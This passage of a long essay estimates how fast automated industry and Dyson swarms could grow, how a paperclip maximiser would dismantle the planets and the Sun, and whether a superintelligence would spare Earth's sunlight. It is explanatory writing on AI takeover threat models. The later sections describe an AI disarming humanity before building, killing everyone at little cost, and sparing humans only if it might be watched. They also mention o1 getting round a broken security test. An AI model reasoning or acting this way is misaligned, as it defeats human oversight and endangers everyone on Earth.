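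Forethought also expects growth to speed up as robots become cheaper. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, it guesses that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings in the number of robots, starting from one doubling a year, the doubling time would fall below two weeks in about six years. As a guide to how short the doubling time could eventually get, it points out that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

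Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, made a more detailed estimate. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The tables make it possible to follow a chain of supplies: steel requires ore and electricity, machinery requires steel, and mines require machinery. With companion data on buildings and equipment, he calculates how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. In simplified form, the balance is

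*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* lists the yearly output of every industry, *Ax* is what production uses up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *Bx* is the stock of equipment needed to produce *x*. The growth rate is *g*, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by *g*.

Suppose, for example, that an economy has only one product, and that a million dollars' worth of factories produces a million dollars' worth of goods a year. If $300,000 goes on materials and $100,000 on replacing worn equipment, $600,000 is left for new factories. The economy then grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in just under 14 months.

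Binder first assumes that labour is free, then adds complications one at a time. The table shows the resulting doubling times in years for factories that run around the clock except for normal maintenance, and for the theoretical limit in which they never stop.

| What the model includes | With normal stops | Without stops |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.88 | 0.55 |
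| More expensive mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 2.2 | 1.2 |

These figures assume no new technology apart from AI and robots that can replace all human labour, with each robot body costing $30,000. They also assume average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. In the original series, raising robot and computing costs tenfold lengthens the doubling time from 0.88 to 1.5 years before any delays are included, although Binder's popular account, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), says that a tenfold increase in robot costs would make no significant difference to the growth rate.

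Today's economy could not immediately grow this fast, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Machinery would have to rise from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 percent to 20 percent. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

A reader asks, on the original page of Binder's first instalment, *AI Industrial Takeoff*, who would want all this output and whether people who had lost their jobs to robots could afford it. The doubt is reasonable for a market economy, but a paperclip maximiser needs no customers and has no consumers to supply, so the fourth row of the table describes it better than the fifth.

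### A solar grid that doubles in weeks

Better technology could shorten the doubling time further. In a later part of the series, Binder designs a solar power system to reproduce as quickly as possible. The central quantity is the energy payback time, the time the equipment takes to produce the energy used to make it. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day produces that much energy in ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 10% per day.

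Modern silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because most of their mass is there to make them last for decades outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months does not need panels that last that long, so Binder's panel needs to last only a year. It is a plastic film that robots roll out over the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, a fortieth as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors. Iron-air batteries store energy for the night.

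With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Once Binder includes the factories that make the equipment and the time they take to build, the shortest possible doubling time is 16 days. The doubling times of his four designs range from 9 to 23 days, and stay at a month or less if every step of the supply chain includes twelve days of transport.

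The design assumes abundant robot labour and decades of engineering progress. The light-absorbing layers use perovskites, which manufacturers have not yet deployed at scale in this form, and one battery catalyst has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also calculates a limit for energy alone. In his model of existing industry, making energy free would cut the doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth. He thinks chips, robots and vehicles might be harder to speed up than power or mining.

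Binder's figures for materials give some support to Armstrong and Sandberg, who allow 81 megajoules per kilogram for processing and losses. He estimates that producing steel takes 13 megajoules per kilogram and producing aluminium takes 76. Armstrong and Sandberg's energy budget therefore looks adequate, and the main doubt is whether the machinery could multiply as quickly as the collectors.

Going from one square kilometre of collectors to a full layer at Mercury's distance from the Sun takes about 55 doublings. The table shows how long this would take if each estimated rate held throughout, which is a large assumption. The table includes a self-replicating space probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980, which Armstrong and Sandberg use as an example of very cautious engineering.

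| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for 55 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's solar grid, with storage and long power lines | 16 days | 2.4 years |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm | 6.5 months | 30 years |
| Forethought's first robot factories | about 1 year | 55 years |
| Binder's automated economy, reinvesting everything | 1.2 years | 66 years |
| Binder's automated economy, with consumption | 2.2 years | 120 years |
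| Freitas's probe | 500 years | 28,000 years |

Neither Binder nor Forethought made these estimates for space. Mercury takes 88 days to go round the Sun, so moving collectors to their places around its orbit could easily take longer than 16 days. The rows for ordinary industry are more informative. By those estimates, a swarm would take several decades to a little over a century, if Earth's industrial methods worked equally well on Mercury and heat did not hinder construction.

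### What could slow the builders down

A self-replicating industry has to make all its own parts, because relying on imports for even a tiny share would eventually limit its growth. If chips from Earth made up only a millionth of the mass of the collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, the chips would weigh about 165 trillion tonnes, more than 80,000 times the world's yearly steel production. Chip-making would therefore have to move into space early, along with its long supply chain.

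Binder responds to a similar worry, that tasks machines can't do would limit growth. If people still had to handle one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. His argument works well for the first few years of growth on Earth, but a twentyfold increase is only about four of the 55 doublings, so building a swarm would require essentially complete automation for nearly all of the growth.

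Experiments could also take longer than calculations suggest. Engineers can speed up some tests of how materials age, but the surest way to find out whether a panel lasts a year is to leave it outside for a year. Thinking harder doesn't always produce a better process. Binder notes that attempts to replace the energy-intensive method of making titanium have all failed, and that the best iron and aluminium plants have barely moved closer to their theoretical energy limits in decades. Tests on Mercury would be slower still. BepiColombo, a European and Japanese spacecraft launched in 2018, was planned to take seven years to get there, including nine flybys of planets. A fast-growing space industry could send equipment more quickly by using more fuel, but its first designs would have to work despite engineers' limited experience of conditions there.

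The time needed to build a Dyson swarm does not include the time needed to invent the technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody has tried to estimate how long that invention would take. It gives the example of AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a vast population of superhuman AIs will probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light within a year or two of starting work. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but it objects that the time to any particular technology also depends on how hard that technology is to develop, which people have thought about much less.

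Epoch AI considers the comparison with fruit flies weak evidence because it shows that physical things can double very fast, but not that machines able to rebuild an entire economy could do so. It finds Armstrong and Sandberg's work on probes more impressive because the work describes a detailed route to a future technology within known physics. However, Armstrong and Sandberg don't specify how many AIs would work on the problem, how capable or fast those AIs would be, or what equipment they would start with. Binder's solar design is the only public example Epoch AI can think of that combines this kind of detailed engineering with explicit assumptions about AI.

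This kind of engineering forecast has sometimes worked. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. The writer Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide network of communications satellites about 19 years ahead. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful cases, and that a full record including failures might look much worse. Both men were also right about what was possible but could not say when somebody would build it.

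Someone who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar criticism. They think Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The gap between possibility and likelihood is wider for a Dyson swarm, since the calculations start with an automated industry already at work on another planet.

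Epoch AI proposes choosing a technology, stating exactly what the AIs can do, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. This doesn't require modelling a superintelligence, because if a billion AIs with the abilities of top human experts could develop the technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. For a Dyson swarm, this means estimating how long such a workforce would take to design, test and land the first mine that could copy itself.

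## What a maximiser would do with the Solar System and what would be left for Earth

A Dyson swarm would be as useful to a paperclip maximiser as to an AI with the goal of proving theorems or launching probes, because all three need power. A complete swarm might be the end state for some AIs, but a paperclip maximiser would keep it only while its power led to more paperclips than its metal would make. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm would weigh about 1.7 × 10^23 kilograms. If it were all iron, the maximiser could eventually melt it down into 1.7 × 10^26 one-gram paperclips.

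### How many paperclips the Solar System would make

Iron makes up about a third of the Earth's mass, enough for about 2 × 10^27 paperclips of one gram each. The Sun is a little over 0.1 percent iron, but it is so massive that it holds more than a thousand times as much iron as the Earth. The table shows roughly how much energy it takes to pull each body apart against its own gravity, and how long the Sun takes to give off that much energy.

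| Body | Iron (kg) | One-gram paperclips | Energy to take it apart (joules) | Time for the Sun to radiate that energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 2 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^30 | 80 minutes |
| Earth | 2 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^32 | about a week |
| Sun | 3 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^41 | about 30 million years |

These times hold only if every joule does useful work. Waste heat would slow the dismantling, as it would on Mercury. If the Earth's surface stayed at 2,000 K and launching produced as much waste heat as useful work, dismantling the planet would take about 17,000 years.

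Extracting a kilogram of iron from the Sun takes about a million times as much energy as extracting one from the Earth. A paperclip maximiser would therefore mine the planets first and the Sun last. The Earth has less than a thousandth of the available iron, but its iron is among the easiest to extract, so the Sun's larger supply would give the maximiser no reason to spare the Earth.

The number of paperclips could be much higher. One gram is an arbitrary weight, and a machine would make the smallest object that qualified as a paperclip under its goal. It might also make its own iron. The Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, and fusing light elements into heavier ones releases energy up to iron. If a machine could turn the entire Sun into iron, it would get nearly 2 × 10^33 one-gram paperclips, some 700 times as many as from the iron already there. Massive stars make iron this way at the end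 of their lives, at temperatures of billions of degrees, but nobody knows how to build a reactor that could.

The machine could not keep all its paperclips in one pile, because a pile as heavy as the Earth would crush the paperclips in the middle into a solid ball of metal. It would have to store them in many smaller piles on separate orbits and reserve some fuel to protect the piles from collisions.

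### Taking the Sun apart

Astronomers have studied star lifting, the removal of matter from a star, as a way of keeping the Earth habitable. The Sun is slowly brightening and will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few billion years. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculated that removing about 2 × 10^19 kilograms a year, 2 percent of the mass of Ceres, would slow the Sun's fusion enough to keep the sunlight reaching the Earth constant. The Sun would last 10 billion years longer if the removed matter stayed inside the Earth's orbit, and 6 billion years longer if it left the Solar System.

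Lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes at least 2 × 10^11 joules, so this programme would use about a three-thousandth of the Sun's output. A paperclip maximiser that used the whole output for lifting would remove 3,000 times as much material, nearly the mass of the Moon every year. Scoggins and Kipping also consider using lasers to strengthen the solar wind, a published method that needs about a hundred times as much energy per kilogram. With that method, dismantling the Sun would take as much energy as it now emits in 3 billion years.

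The supply of power would also shrink as the machine removed mass from the Sun, because a star with half the Sun's mass gives off less than a tenth as much light. The machine could replace the lost power by fusing some of the hydrogen it had lifted. Turning one kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases enough energy to lift more than 3,000 kilograms from the Sun's surface. The swarm would then be most useful at the start, supplying power until fusion reactors could take over.

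Even if the machine spared the Earth, dismantling the Sun would leave the planet without sunlight. It could also change the Earth's orbit. If the machine slowly removed half of the Sun's mass and moved it beyond the Earth's orbit, the Earth would end up twice as far from what remained of the Sun.

### Whether other AIs would also dismantle the Sun

Some people expect any sufficiently advanced AI to take the Sun apart, probably within the next 10,000 years. They point out that the Sun contains nearly all the mass within four light-years of the Earth, and that mass has many uses besides making paperclips. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that the maximum speed of a computer is proportional to its total energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. Reversible computers could reuse their energy, so an AI that had them might care more about material to build them than sunlight to run them.

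Critics doubt that an AI could remove half of the Sun's mass in 10,000 years, because it would need about 1,600 times the Sun's present power output. Fusing a quantity of hydrogen equal to a sixth of Jupiter's mass would release enough energy, but getting rid of the waste heat would be much harder. If the equipment produced as much heat as useful work, it would give off as much heat as 1,600 Suns, and its radiators would have to be far larger than the Earth's orbit to stay cool enough for ordinary machinery to survive. The 10,000-year forecast therefore depends on technology that nobody has yet described in detail.

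Another criticism is that the Sun may already be in its most useful form, since an AI that took it apart would probably fuse much of the hydrogen anyway. An AI that is meant to maximise computation in the near term therefore has a good reason to leave the Sun burning. The Sun is a working reactor that needs no maintenance, and a thin swarm can collect its output. Wright found that extra material adds very little speed for computers at the Landauer limit, the minimum energy for erasing information.

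A more patient AI might decide differently. The Sun would radiate about 6 × 10^43 joules over the next 5 billion years at its present brightness. Fusing all of its hydrogen to helium would release more than ten times as much, and an AI that had taken the Sun apart could choose when to use that energy. An AI devoted to computation might therefore leave the Sun alone, remove some of its mass to make it last longer, or dismantle it completely, depending on its computers and on how much it valued the distant future.

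### The argument that an AI would not spare the Earth's sunlight

The Earth's sunlight matters only if an AI leaves the planet alone, perhaps because it needs energy but not more rock. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky responds to supporters of rapid AI development who say that the Solar System is so large that a superintelligence would have no need of the Earth's resources. He accepts that a superintelligence would lose very little energy by leaving a hole in its Dyson swarm for the Earth's sunlight. Seen from the Sun, the Earth covers about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the sky, so he estimates that the hole would reduce the swarm's energy by that fraction. The same fraction of the roughly $170 billion held by the French billionaire Bernard Arnault would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault's wealth is no reason to expect him to send you $77 unless he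 wants to, and that a superintelligence's abundant energy is likewise no reason to expect it to spare the Earth's sunlight.

People often suggest that humans could trade for their sunlight, citing the economic law of comparative advantage, which shows that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 6 hours of labour to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while its neighbour needs 10 hours for either batch. Each wants thirty hot dogs and thirty buns. Without trade, they work 26 and 50 hours. If the first country swaps thirty buns for fifteen hot dogs, they work 25 and 45 hours.

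The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading. It doesn't cover the case where the stronger country could gain even more by taking its neighbour's land. When cars arrived, the work that horses could still do was not always worth the cost of their hay, and many were slaughtered for glue. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 9,000 times as much power as humanity uses. For trade to protect that sunlight, people would have to turn it into something the AI valued more than whatever the AI could make from it. Yudkowsky thinks this would be rather odd, and it is hard to see what the product would be.

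The argument also requires an AI that wants all the energy it can get. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building more tenacious systems because those solve harder problems and earn more money. His example is OpenAI's o1, which found a way round a broken part of a 2024 security test instead of giving up. He also argues that if training gave an AI a hundred different wants, at least one would probably benefit from a little more energy, however much the AI already had, and that would be enough to make it enclose the Sun.

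He compares such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn but has no feelings about pawns. Commenters on the essay countered that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, often gave away points near the end of games it was sure to win, because its goal was to win, not to win by a large margin. One commenter linked to games in which they had captured five or six of Stockfish's pawns before losing. These programs can give up points or pawns because winning is a bounded goal. A paperclip maximiser resembles a Go program that plays for the largest possible margin, and commenters say such programs are much more ruthless.

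### How large a gap the Earth would need

Yudkowsky's estimate of how much sunlight a maximiser would give up to spare the Earth treats the Sun as a point. But the Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth, and light from every part of its disc reaches us. If the Sun were a point, a hole about 2,500 kilometres in radius in a swarm at Mercury's distance would let through the Earth's full share of light. Through a hole that size, we would see only about one part in 30,000 of the real Sun's disc. Midday would be brighter than a night with a full moon but far too dark for crops.

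For the whole Earth to see the whole disc, the gap has to have a radius of

*R*ₛ(1 − *r*/*d*) + *R*ₑ(*r*/*d*)

where *R*ₛ and *R*ₑ are the radii of the Sun and the Earth, *r* is the swarm's distance from the Sun and *d* is the Earth's. At Mercury's distance *r*/*d* is about 0.39, so the gap is about 430,000 kilometres in radius, larger than the Moon's distance from the Earth. It takes up about 1.4 × 10^−5 of the sphere, some 30,000 times the published figure. For Arnault, that would be $2.3 million.

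The gap also has to follow the Earth around the Sun. An empty band around the swarm in the plane of the Earth's orbit would keep the Earth in sunlight all year, but only collectors that float on the pressure of sunlight could stay out of the band. Every free orbit around the Sun either crosses that plane at two points or lies entirely within it.

Orbiting collectors would have to turn edge-on as they passed between the Sun and the Earth, or keep to a timetable that left the line of sight clear. Each pass would take a few hours. Averaged over the whole swarm, a collector would lose only about seven minutes of sunlight a year. But the system would have to keep working for as long as anyone depended on it, because the Earth would gradually darken if collectors broke down and drifted.

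A swarm might also let some light through without being designed to. Collectors in random orbits, with just enough total area to cover a sphere around the Sun once, would leave the Earth about 37 percent of its normal sunshine, but an AI trying to capture the rest would add more collectors.

### The problem of heat

Even if a gap in the swarm kept the Earth lit, the planet could still become uninhabitable. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay notes, it would receive its usual sunlight plus a similar amount of infrared radiation from the swarm, which has to give off as much energy as it absorbs. The Earth reflects some of its sunlight, so if it absorbed all of the extra infrared, it would take in about 2.4 times as much energy as it does today. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the temperature at which it radiates to space would then rise by about 60 °C.

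The same calculation shows that a closed swarm would not freeze the Earth, because infrared from the collectors would replace most of the lost warmth. But the planet would be dark, and plants can't use infrared for photosynthesis, so most life would die.

A Dyson swarm outside the Earth's orbit would let sunlight reach the planet but would also heat it. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) found that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere of solar panels were larger than the Earth's orbit, and that even this would need some way to control the planet's temperature. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete sphere of this kind would warm the Earth by 140 °C.

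Peters also considered a partial swarm at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm the Earth by less than 3 °C. pv magazine reports that its panels would cover 22 percent of the sphere at that distance. This would be enough for an AI with modest needs, but a maximiser would also try to use the other 96 percent of the Sun's output.

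A maximiser that wanted to keep the Earth habitable could put up a screen to reflect the swarm's infrared. From the Earth, a swarm at Mercury's distance would look like a warm disc 46 degrees across. A screen 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, with a hole to let sunlight through, could block the disc and would have about 0.003 percent of the swarm's area. The screen would need steering, but it would add little to the resources the project needs.

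### Cheaper ways to light the Earth

Most of the light that passed through the gap would miss the Earth, so an AI would have good reason to find a more efficient way to light it. *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, a LessWrong question, asks how badly a "moderately nice" AI's swarm would affect the Earth, and mentions a suggestion that such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to us using few resources.

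Mirrors could focus sunlight onto the Earth, but only from nearby. The Sun's disc is so wide that a mirror at Mercury's distance would, at best, light up an area about 170 times as wide as the planet. Mirrors within about 1.4 million kilometres of the Earth could focus the light tightly enough. The AI could let light out through a much smaller gap and use these nearby mirrors to gather the part that would otherwise miss the planet.

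A maximiser could also close the gap in its swarm and send the Earth artificial light. If half of the energy used became light that reached the Earth, matching our present sunlight would take about a billionth of the Sun's output. The table expresses these shares of the Sun's output in terms of Arnault's fortune. The last row compares the material the maximiser would forgo by leaving the Earth intact with the iron in the Sun.

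| What the AI gives up | Share | Share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The light that reaches the Earth, with no losses | 4.5 × 10^−10 | $77 |
| Power for artificial light, at 50 percent efficiency | 9 × 10^−10 | $150 |
| A gap that shows the whole Sun | 1.4 × 10^−5 | $2.3 million |
| The Earth's iron | 7 × 10^−4 | $120 million |

### Reasons an AI might pay

The larger cost of a gap doesn't affect Yudkowsky's main argument. An AI that places no value on life on Earth will not pay $77 to spare it, let alone $2.3 million. But the cost matters to people who think an AI would have some small reason to spare us, because they have to show that the reason is strong enough.

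Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an AI might well care about humans a little. An AI with many messy preferences could easily have one that favours leaving existing people alone, and satisfying it might take as little as a trillionth of the AI's resources. Humans also have a better claim than a stranger asking Arnault for money, because they are asking to keep what they already have. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay points out that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for others would have been right. Yudkowsky replies that Arnault chose what to spend it on, and that there are far more possible uses for $77 than even Arnault could pay for.

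A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 trillion watts, nearly twenty times what humanity uses but only a 450th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. No method in the table could provide normal daylight with that much power, but it could keep everyone alive. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts. If artificially lit farms turned 1 percent of their electricity into food, feeding everyone would take about a fifth of the available power. An AI that cared only enough to spare this much might therefore save the people but not the forests and oceans.

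An AI that expected to control a whole galaxy could give up much more power. A trillionth of a galaxy's output is about a tenth of the Sun's, thousands of times the power lost through the gap. But the AI would have to decide what to do with the Earth long before it had a galaxy, so this helps the Earth only if the AI plans its energy use over its whole future.

Even an AI that cares about humans may not care in a way we would welcome. One commenter suggests it might value some particular process in human brains and fill the universe with chips that imitate it, and another worries about outcomes worse than death.

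Humans could bargain only if they had something to offer the AI or a way to threaten it. A critic of the essay argues that a powerful AI would compare what it would lose by attacking people with what it would gain, and that both could be small. The United States could easily invade Costa Rica but doesn't because it would gain so little. Others reply that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone and lose almost nothing.

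Humans might be able to threaten a Dyson swarm more easily than most things such an AI could build. Lacki estimates that a chain of collisions could wreck a crowded swarm in days, so a few well-aimed missiles might do far more damage than the Earth's sunlight is worth to the AI. But this threat would also give the AI a strong reason to disarm everyone before it started building, and an AI able to take Mercury apart could probably do so.

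The remaining reply is that the AI could never be sure it was not being watched. It might be in a simulation built to test how it treated its creators, or it might one day meet an alien AI that judged it by its record. If it expects any observers to take away everything it has for blocking the Sun, it should spare our sunlight when it thinks the chance of being watched is greater than the share of its energy it would give up. That threshold is one in 2 billion with perfectly efficient lighting and one in 73,000 with the gap.

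Some people hope to strengthen this reason by promising now that, if humanity survives, it will run many simulations of AI takeovers and reward every AI that spares the simulated Earth with ten real planets. A machine that valued all planets equally would spare Earth if it thought its chance of being in such a simulation was more than one in eleven.

The weakness of these arguments is that somebody could just as well be testing whether the AI wastes energy on its creators. If the two possibilities are equally likely, they cancel out. Supporters answer that humans are more likely than anyone else to simulate this moment in their own history and to care how it ends. That seems reasonable, but a superintelligence would be much better than we are at estimating the odds, and might find them too low.

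*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky's book with the researcher Nate Soares, still describes an AI that consumes the Earth for its resources as the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI. A paperclip maximiser would have even less reason to spare us, because by definition it has no concern for humans, and it would have to give up the Earth's iron as well as the sunlight. The possibility of being watched would justify that loss only if the maximiser put the probability above about one in 1,400.

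## How competition could lead to the same end without a single maximiser

A paperclip maximiser would take the Sun's energy to make more paperclips. Many companies, countries or AIs with moderate goals might together end up taking it too, even if hardly any of them intended to, because the few that kept expanding would come to own most of the resources.

### Why the fastest to expand end up with most

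Suppose a group owning one millionth of the world's wealth increases it by 2 percent a year, while everyone else's grows by 1 percent. After about 1,400 years the group owns half of everything, and less than 500 years later it owns 99 percent. If everyone else's wealth stays constant and the group doubles its own every year, it reaches half in 20 years. People who care less about growth end up with a smaller share, even if nobody changes their mind about whether growth is good.

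The argument from selection works only if a group's successors keep its habits, there is still something to expand into, and nobody stops them.

The Amish, a Christian community in North America known for large families, are a real example. They grew from about 5,000 people in 1900 to about 400,000 in the mid-2020s, doubling roughly every 20 years. At that rate they would outnumber today's world population in under 300 years. Falling birth rates elsewhere don't settle whether Dyson was right to assume that a species keeps growing, because a small group that keeps growing can eventually become the majority. But the Amish have grown this fast only because most of their children stay in the community and their neighbours sell them farmland. They also live without much modern machinery, so energy use need not grow as fast as population.

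In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used selection to predict the behaviour of interstellar colonists without knowing what they value and with only weak assumptions about their technology. If colony ships travel at close to the speed of light, nobody behind them can catch up to enforce a rule, so the colonists at the frontier will be descendants of whoever spread fastest. Hanson used this to work out which places they would settle, how long they would stay, and how many ships they would send on.

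In a made-up example, one kind of colony launches two ships after 10 years, and another waits 40 years and launches eight. If the journeys take no time, the impatient kind has 16 ships after 40 years and the patient kind has eight. If each journey takes 20 years, the patient kind has eight colonies after 60 years and the impatient kind has four. Distances and technology determine which behaviour wins, regardless of what the colonists prefer.

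Hanson's result gives only limited support for Dyson swarms. Selection at the frontier rewards speed over thorough use of resources, and his model predicts large quiet regions with vast unused resources. Anyone who expects a swarm around every star needs a further argument about the colonists who stay behind. Within the solar system, light-speed delays are also too short to protect competitors from government control. Sunlight reaches Neptune in about four hours, so a government on Earth would soon know about a runaway mining company anywhere among the planets and might be able to stop it.

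In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom argued that unrestrained competition could eliminate much of what makes life worth living, and that preventing this might take a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level with no rivals. A singleton could protect the Sun, but it could also have the goals of a paperclip maximiser.

### How much a race would weed out

Whether competition would destroy every value except growth depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that two groups start out equal. One reinvests its whole surplus, and the other always spends 1 percent of its surplus on something else, such as art or wildlife. The second group's growth rate is 1 percent lower, so it doubles 99 times while its rival doubles 100 times, and ends up half as large.

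The race to complete a swarm at Mercury's distance would be shorter, at about 55 doublings.

| Share of surplus spent on other things | Size compared with a rival that has doubled 55 times |
|---|---|
| 0.0014 percent | 99.95 percent |
| 1 percent | 68 percent |
| 10 percent | 2 percent |
| 50 percent | about one part in 190 million |

Large commitments to anything but growth would nearly vanish, but small ones would survive. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, made the related point in a 2012 essay, *Spreading Happiness to the Stars Seems Little Harder than Just Spreading*, that colonists who care about welfare can expand first and act on their values later, so selection for expansion need not eliminate kindness.

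The first row of the table gives the share of a swarm's output lost through a gap that leaves the whole Sun visible from Earth. That share is too small for competition on growth alone to force anyone to darken the planet. But the gap works only if every owner leaves it open. An owner who leaves a position empty for the Earth's sake loses a little power, and if a rival puts a collector there, the Earth loses the light anyway. A single AI that cared slightly about us could decide to leave the gap, but a thousand such AIs would need an agreement and some way to enforce it.

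### Whether companies are already paperclip maximisers

The technology writer Nicholas Carr suggests in his essay *Is AI the Paperclip?* that the thought experiment describes the present, with AI as the paperclip, the product for which an industry is using up more and more of the world's resources. Others had already compared companies with maximisers. The science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a 2017 talk, and the writer Ted Chiang argued the same year that people in Silicon Valley imagine a ruthless superintelligence because they are used to companies that put growth above everything else.

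Bostrom's 2003 paper rules out part of the comparison by arguing that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, because they are not intellects and in many fields they do worse than one human brain. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Carr could accept this, since something can pursue a single goal without being very intelligent. But in the thought experiment, the machine's ability makes its goal dangerous, and a company has much less power because people can tax it, sue it or break it up.

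Prices also limit how much a company produces, whereas a paperclip maximiser would keep making paperclips after it ran out of customers. Suppose a company can sell one billion paperclips at 9 cents each, and the price falls by a cent for every extra billion it sells. If each paperclip costs 2 cents to make, the company earns most by selling four billion at 6 cents, for a profit of $160 million. If automation cuts the cost to nothing, the most profitable output rises only to five billion.

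However, the company is maximising money, and money isn't tied to one product. When people have enough paperclips, the owners can put their profits into steel or data centres, so total investment can keep growing. Many owners want to spend their money, which slows this growth. Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid out more than $1.5 trillion to shareholders in dividends and share buybacks in 2024, which they could otherwise have invested. In Binder's automated economy, spending of this kind nearly halves the rate of growth.

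Selection could wear down this restraint too, because firms that pay out less can grow faster. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that markets select the firms that make profits, whether through planning or luck. His argument supports Carr's comparison better than any claim about what executives want. It also limits the comparison, because a firm that expands at a loss eventually goes bankrupt, so markets reward using more resources only while somebody will pay for the result.

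At present a company's customer is nearly always a person, or a firm that sells to people. If AIs owned property and bought from each other, a mining company could sell metal to a robot maker and buy its robots, and both could grow with no human customer in the chain. The economy as a whole would then look much more like a maximiser, though no company in it would need an unusual goal. This possibility depends largely on whether the law lets machines own things and whether the people who own the machines keep wanting more.

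### The plan for a million computing satellites

SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) on 30 January 2026 for permission to put up to a million satellites into orbit as data centres. The FCC's notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), quotes the application's description of the system as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization". SpaceX also gave a more ordinary reason in March, when it told its critics in *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it wanted to meet "surging demand for AI computing capacity" with solar energy and cooling by radiation.

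Musk had described longer-term aims in February, when he announced that SpaceX was taking over his AI company xAI. He wrote that harnessing even a millionth of the Sun's energy would mean using over a million times as much energy as civilisation now does. He proposed building satellites on the Moon and launching them electromagnetically. He thought this could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of computing a year and in time capture a "non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power.

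The FCC approved the constellation, which SpaceX calls Starmind, on 25 November 2026. *« Civilisation de Kardachev de type II »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that the regulator adopted the application's language and said the project would bring humanity closer to a Type II civilisation. The FCC also gave competition as a reason. *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation* (David, 2026) quotes its finding that the grant serves the public interest because it "advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence".

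CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX's Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* gives the most detailed account of the conditions. The satellites may fly between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up and will communicate mainly by laser. They may use two radio bands only for backup and emergency control. In those bands they have no protection against interference from others and must stop transmitting if they cause harmful interference. The licence lasts 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. The FCC postponed a decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some satellites without burning them up in the atmosphere.

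SpaceX had asked for an exemption from the usual deployment deadlines, but the FCC set four. One satellite must be working by November 2033, 100,000 by November 2035, 500,000 by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* reports that the authorisation does not specify whether SpaceX must launch all million. If the company only just met each deadline and deployed all million, it would have to add about 680 satellites a day in the last two years, equal to its present fleet of more than 11,000 every 16 days.

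Marcia Smith reports in *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) that the FCC sets deadlines so that companies don't hold frequencies that others want to use. The deadlines are sensible, but they also reward expansion, because a company keeps its claim by building. Nine companies, five of them American, are planning orbital data centres, and Chinese state media have announced an industrial-scale "Space Cloud" by 2030. Each has a reason to move before the others do, whether or not it aims to move up the Kardashev scale.

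### The objections

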